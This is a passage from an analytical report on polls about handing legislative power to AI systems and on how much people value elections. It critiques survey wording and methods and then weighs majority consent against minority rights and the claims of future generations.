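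The best-known figures on AI government come from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021). In the nine European countries surveyed, 51 per cent of respondents favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Support was 66 per cent in Spain, 31 per cent in Britain, 40 per cent in the United States and 75 per cent in China. More than 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favour, while most people over 55 were against. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that the survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, or about 250 per country, so a national figure could easily be wrong by six points.

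The wording of the question casts doubt on Lechterman's view that the results suggest a very strong attraction to improving politics with AI. Respondents had to say how they felt about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". This combines at least three proposals. Someone might want fewer politicians regardless of who or what replaced them, and hardly anyone objects to having their interests maximised. Some respondents might have answered differently if the algorithm maximised the interests of the whole country, or of the company that built it.

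The question also had no "don't know" option, although IE University offered one in many of its other questions. When it asked Europeans whether Europe should side with the United States or China, 41 per cent said they did not know. Some of the 51 per cent probably had no settled opinion about algorithms in parliament either.

No one also said how many seats the algorithm would get. If it held 50 of 500 seats, citizens would still elect the other 450 members. So support for the proposal is poor evidence that people would give up equal say. In China the proposal would not reduce equal say, since citizens do not choose the national legislature in free elections. IE University nevertheless announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with robots.

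Other answers in the same survey suggest that the result reflects frustration with politicians more than trust in machines. Only 8 per cent of Europeans would rather have a robot than a human perform a medical test, and about a third would rather have an AI system than a civil servant decide on their welfare payments. Europeans in the survey also thought that ending corruption would do most to restore their belief in democracy, and 72 per cent wanted to vote by smartphone, which suggests that they still want to vote.

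IE University had asked a blunter question two years earlier. About a quarter of 2,500 adults in seven European countries said they would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). The wording may not explain the whole rise from 25 to 51 per cent, because the two polls covered different countries and the pandemic began between them. But European opinion about democracy is unlikely to have changed so much in two years.

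### Newer polls

More recently, pollsters asked young Americans about a much larger loss of power. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* found that 41 per cent of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system control over the majority of public policy decisions, while 49 per cent were opposed. The pollsters surveyed 1,496 people in late 2025 for the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank. Support was 55 per cent among conservatives, 45 per cent among moderates and 28 per cent among liberals, according to The Washington Times (2025).

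This result is harder to explain away than IE University's, because respondents were told what would be lost and promised nothing in return. Only 35 per cent of the same people said that an AI system should control all of the world's largest militaries, even though the question gave reducing deaths in war as the purpose. Perhaps they feared an AI system with weapons more than they valued fewer deaths, or did not believe it would reduce them.

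However, surveys of young adults can greatly exaggerate support for unusual ideas. When Pew tested an online panel of volunteers, 12 per cent of those under 30 said that they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Some were presumably rushing through the questions for a small payment. The problem was worse among people who said they were Hispanic, the group that most supported letting AI decide people's rights in the Rasmussen poll, at 50 per cent. Rasmussen Reports interviewed people by telephone as well as online, so the problem may be smaller there, but the 41 per cent is probably too high. A newer concern is that AI bots are answering surveys, which worried 80 per cent of Americans in Verasight's March 2026 poll, *Views on AI in elections*.

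Polls of all American adults show less enthusiasm for AI. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 23 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. It also found that 32 per cent trusted AI to make unbiased decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which covers a survey wave from August 2026, reports that people were somewhat comfortable with a role for AI but did not want it to make the final decision. This is close to the distinction between advice and rule. The finding does not show why people draw that distinction, because someone who distrusts AI and someone who values having a say would both keep the final decision for humans.

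### From prices to lives

These prices can be roughly converted into lives. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules. The median American price for elections, 119 per cent of a $6,000 monthly income, comes to about $86,000 a year. At $13 million per death, an American would pay that much to avoid a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 150. In the invented country, that risk would mean 330,000 deaths a year, more than half of all deaths there. If the value of preventing a death were the same multiple of income in China, the lower Chinese price would still justify about 75,000 deaths a year in the invented country.

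Part of the explanation is that each extra dollar is worth less to people as they get more money, whereas the $13 million comes from much smaller sums that people pay to avoid small risks. If doubling anybody's income does the same amount of good, as is commonly assumed, the American figure falls to about 220,000 deaths, which is still more than twice the gap in the largest version of the example.

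It seems much more likely that hypothetical money is a poor measure than that people value elections far more than most philosophers have suggested, because participants in these experiments put a high price on almost everything. In 2023, for example, French participants wanted 55 per cent of an average income to live in a society where connections mattered more than effort. People also move from democracies to places without free elections for much smaller rewards than the experiments would lead us to expect. Millions of Indians and Filipinos work in the Gulf monarchies, often for several times what they could earn at home. Most of them remain citizens of a democracy and can go back, so they have not given up their say permanently, but they live for years under governments they cannot vote out.

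The comparisons between goods are more believable than the amounts of money. In most countries in the 2026 experiment, people valued living in a society where people were rarely, rather than frequently, afraid to walk alone at night at about one average monthly income. That is about as much as Mexicans valued elections and several times as much as people in China did. People in Singapore valued safety more than any other feature. Many people would apparently give up elections to feel much safer, though fear of walking at night is not the same as the risk of dying.

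### What the price includes

Adserà and colleagues think their 2026 estimates arguably capture "intrinsic" support for democracy, because income, inequality, health care and social mobility varied separately from elections. Unlike this report, they count valuing elections for holding governments accountable as intrinsic support, although accountability is at least partly a way of getting better government. They also accept that respondents might see elections as a way of keeping policies such as public health care.

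The second possibility matters because a society without elections that offers a high income today may not offer it in ten years, and respondents could reasonably expect its government to jail critics, even though the description did not mention prisons. The 2024 experiment specified some of these features, such as censorship and obedience to the courts, but no short description could specify them all. What respondents would give up for elections therefore probably reflects a great deal of instrumental value. An experiment could separate instrumental from intrinsic value by telling respondents that the good results were permanent and certain, though some would not believe it, as with stipulations about a perfect AI system.

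The prices are also measured in the respondent's own income. She would give up everyone's vote, including the votes of people who would never agree, but only her own salary is sure to rise. Respondents in the 2023 experiment seemed to care little about the benefits to others. Americans valued living in a country 10 per cent richer at about 1 per cent of an average income, and the estimate was not clearly different from zero. The outcome gap consists mostly of other people's lives, so these experiments are weak evidence of how far citizens would go to save them. Someone might refuse to give up elections for a tripled salary but agree to do it to save 5,000 strangers a year, because the first seems greedy and the second generous.

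Even a perfect measurement of what people would trade for democracy would describe their attitudes, not which trades are justified. Before 1914 many British and American women campaigned against giving women the vote, but their willingness to do without it did not justify denying it to them or anyone else. Chinese respondents put a lower value on democracy than Argentinians do, but this does not show that they have less claim to an equal say. Nor does the high value Argentinians put on democracy show that they may let large numbers of people die to keep it.

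### When willingness would matter

On some accounts, though, democracy's value depends partly on what people want. If having a say is good for citizens because they care about governing themselves, it is worth less to people who do not care. On the equal-status account, their indifference has little effect on democracy's value.

Public attitudes also affect the outcome gap, since people may resist a law made by an AI system even if they would have accepted the same law from their legislature. Polls are a reasonable way to estimate how many people would resist, whether or not they are right to.

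People's willingness to trade democracy away would matter most if they voted to hand power over. A vote seems to answer the complaint that somebody imposed the new system on them. Estlund's objection to rule by unrecognised experts would be much weaker if citizens had chosen the expert, and a consistent democrat might feel bound to accept the result.

But a majority can consent only for itself. Suppose 60 per cent of the invented country's citizens put no value on their say and the other 40 per cent value it at 44 hours of life a year. If the AI system would avert 2,000 deaths a year, the majority would vote for it. Yet the minority's say is worth as much in total as averting about 3,300 deaths a year, so on the pluralist view the country should keep democracy. Votes don't reflect how much each person stands to lose, so the opposite error is also possible, if a majority that mildly prefers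 elections outvotes a minority whose lives depend on better policy.

John Stuart Mill argued that a person cannot use her freedom to sell herself into slavery, since that would end the freedom that made the sale legitimate. Giving up elections is much less terrible than slavery, and all citizens would lose the vote together, but his argument still supports a distinction between delegating power and abandoning it. Voters' consent still means something as long as they can take power back at the next election. Otherwise, a single vote binds people who later change their minds.

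The surveys suggest that many people would change their answers depending on the wording and timing of the question. Support for AI rule appeared to double between IE University's two polls when the question changed, and willingness to give up liberties fell during the pandemic once the first fear had passed. A referendum held after a disaster, with a question that promised to maximise everyone's interests, might win a majority that did not exist a year earlier or later. A country could guard against this by holding two votes several years apart on the same neutrally worded question and requiring more than a bare majority in both.

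That would not help people who were too young to vote or not yet born. After 30 years of 625,000 births a year, over a third of the invented country's population would have been born since the first vote. If the arrangement were permanent, they would live under a government they had not chosen and could not remove. A renewal vote would at least let them decide for themselves how much a say in government was worth.
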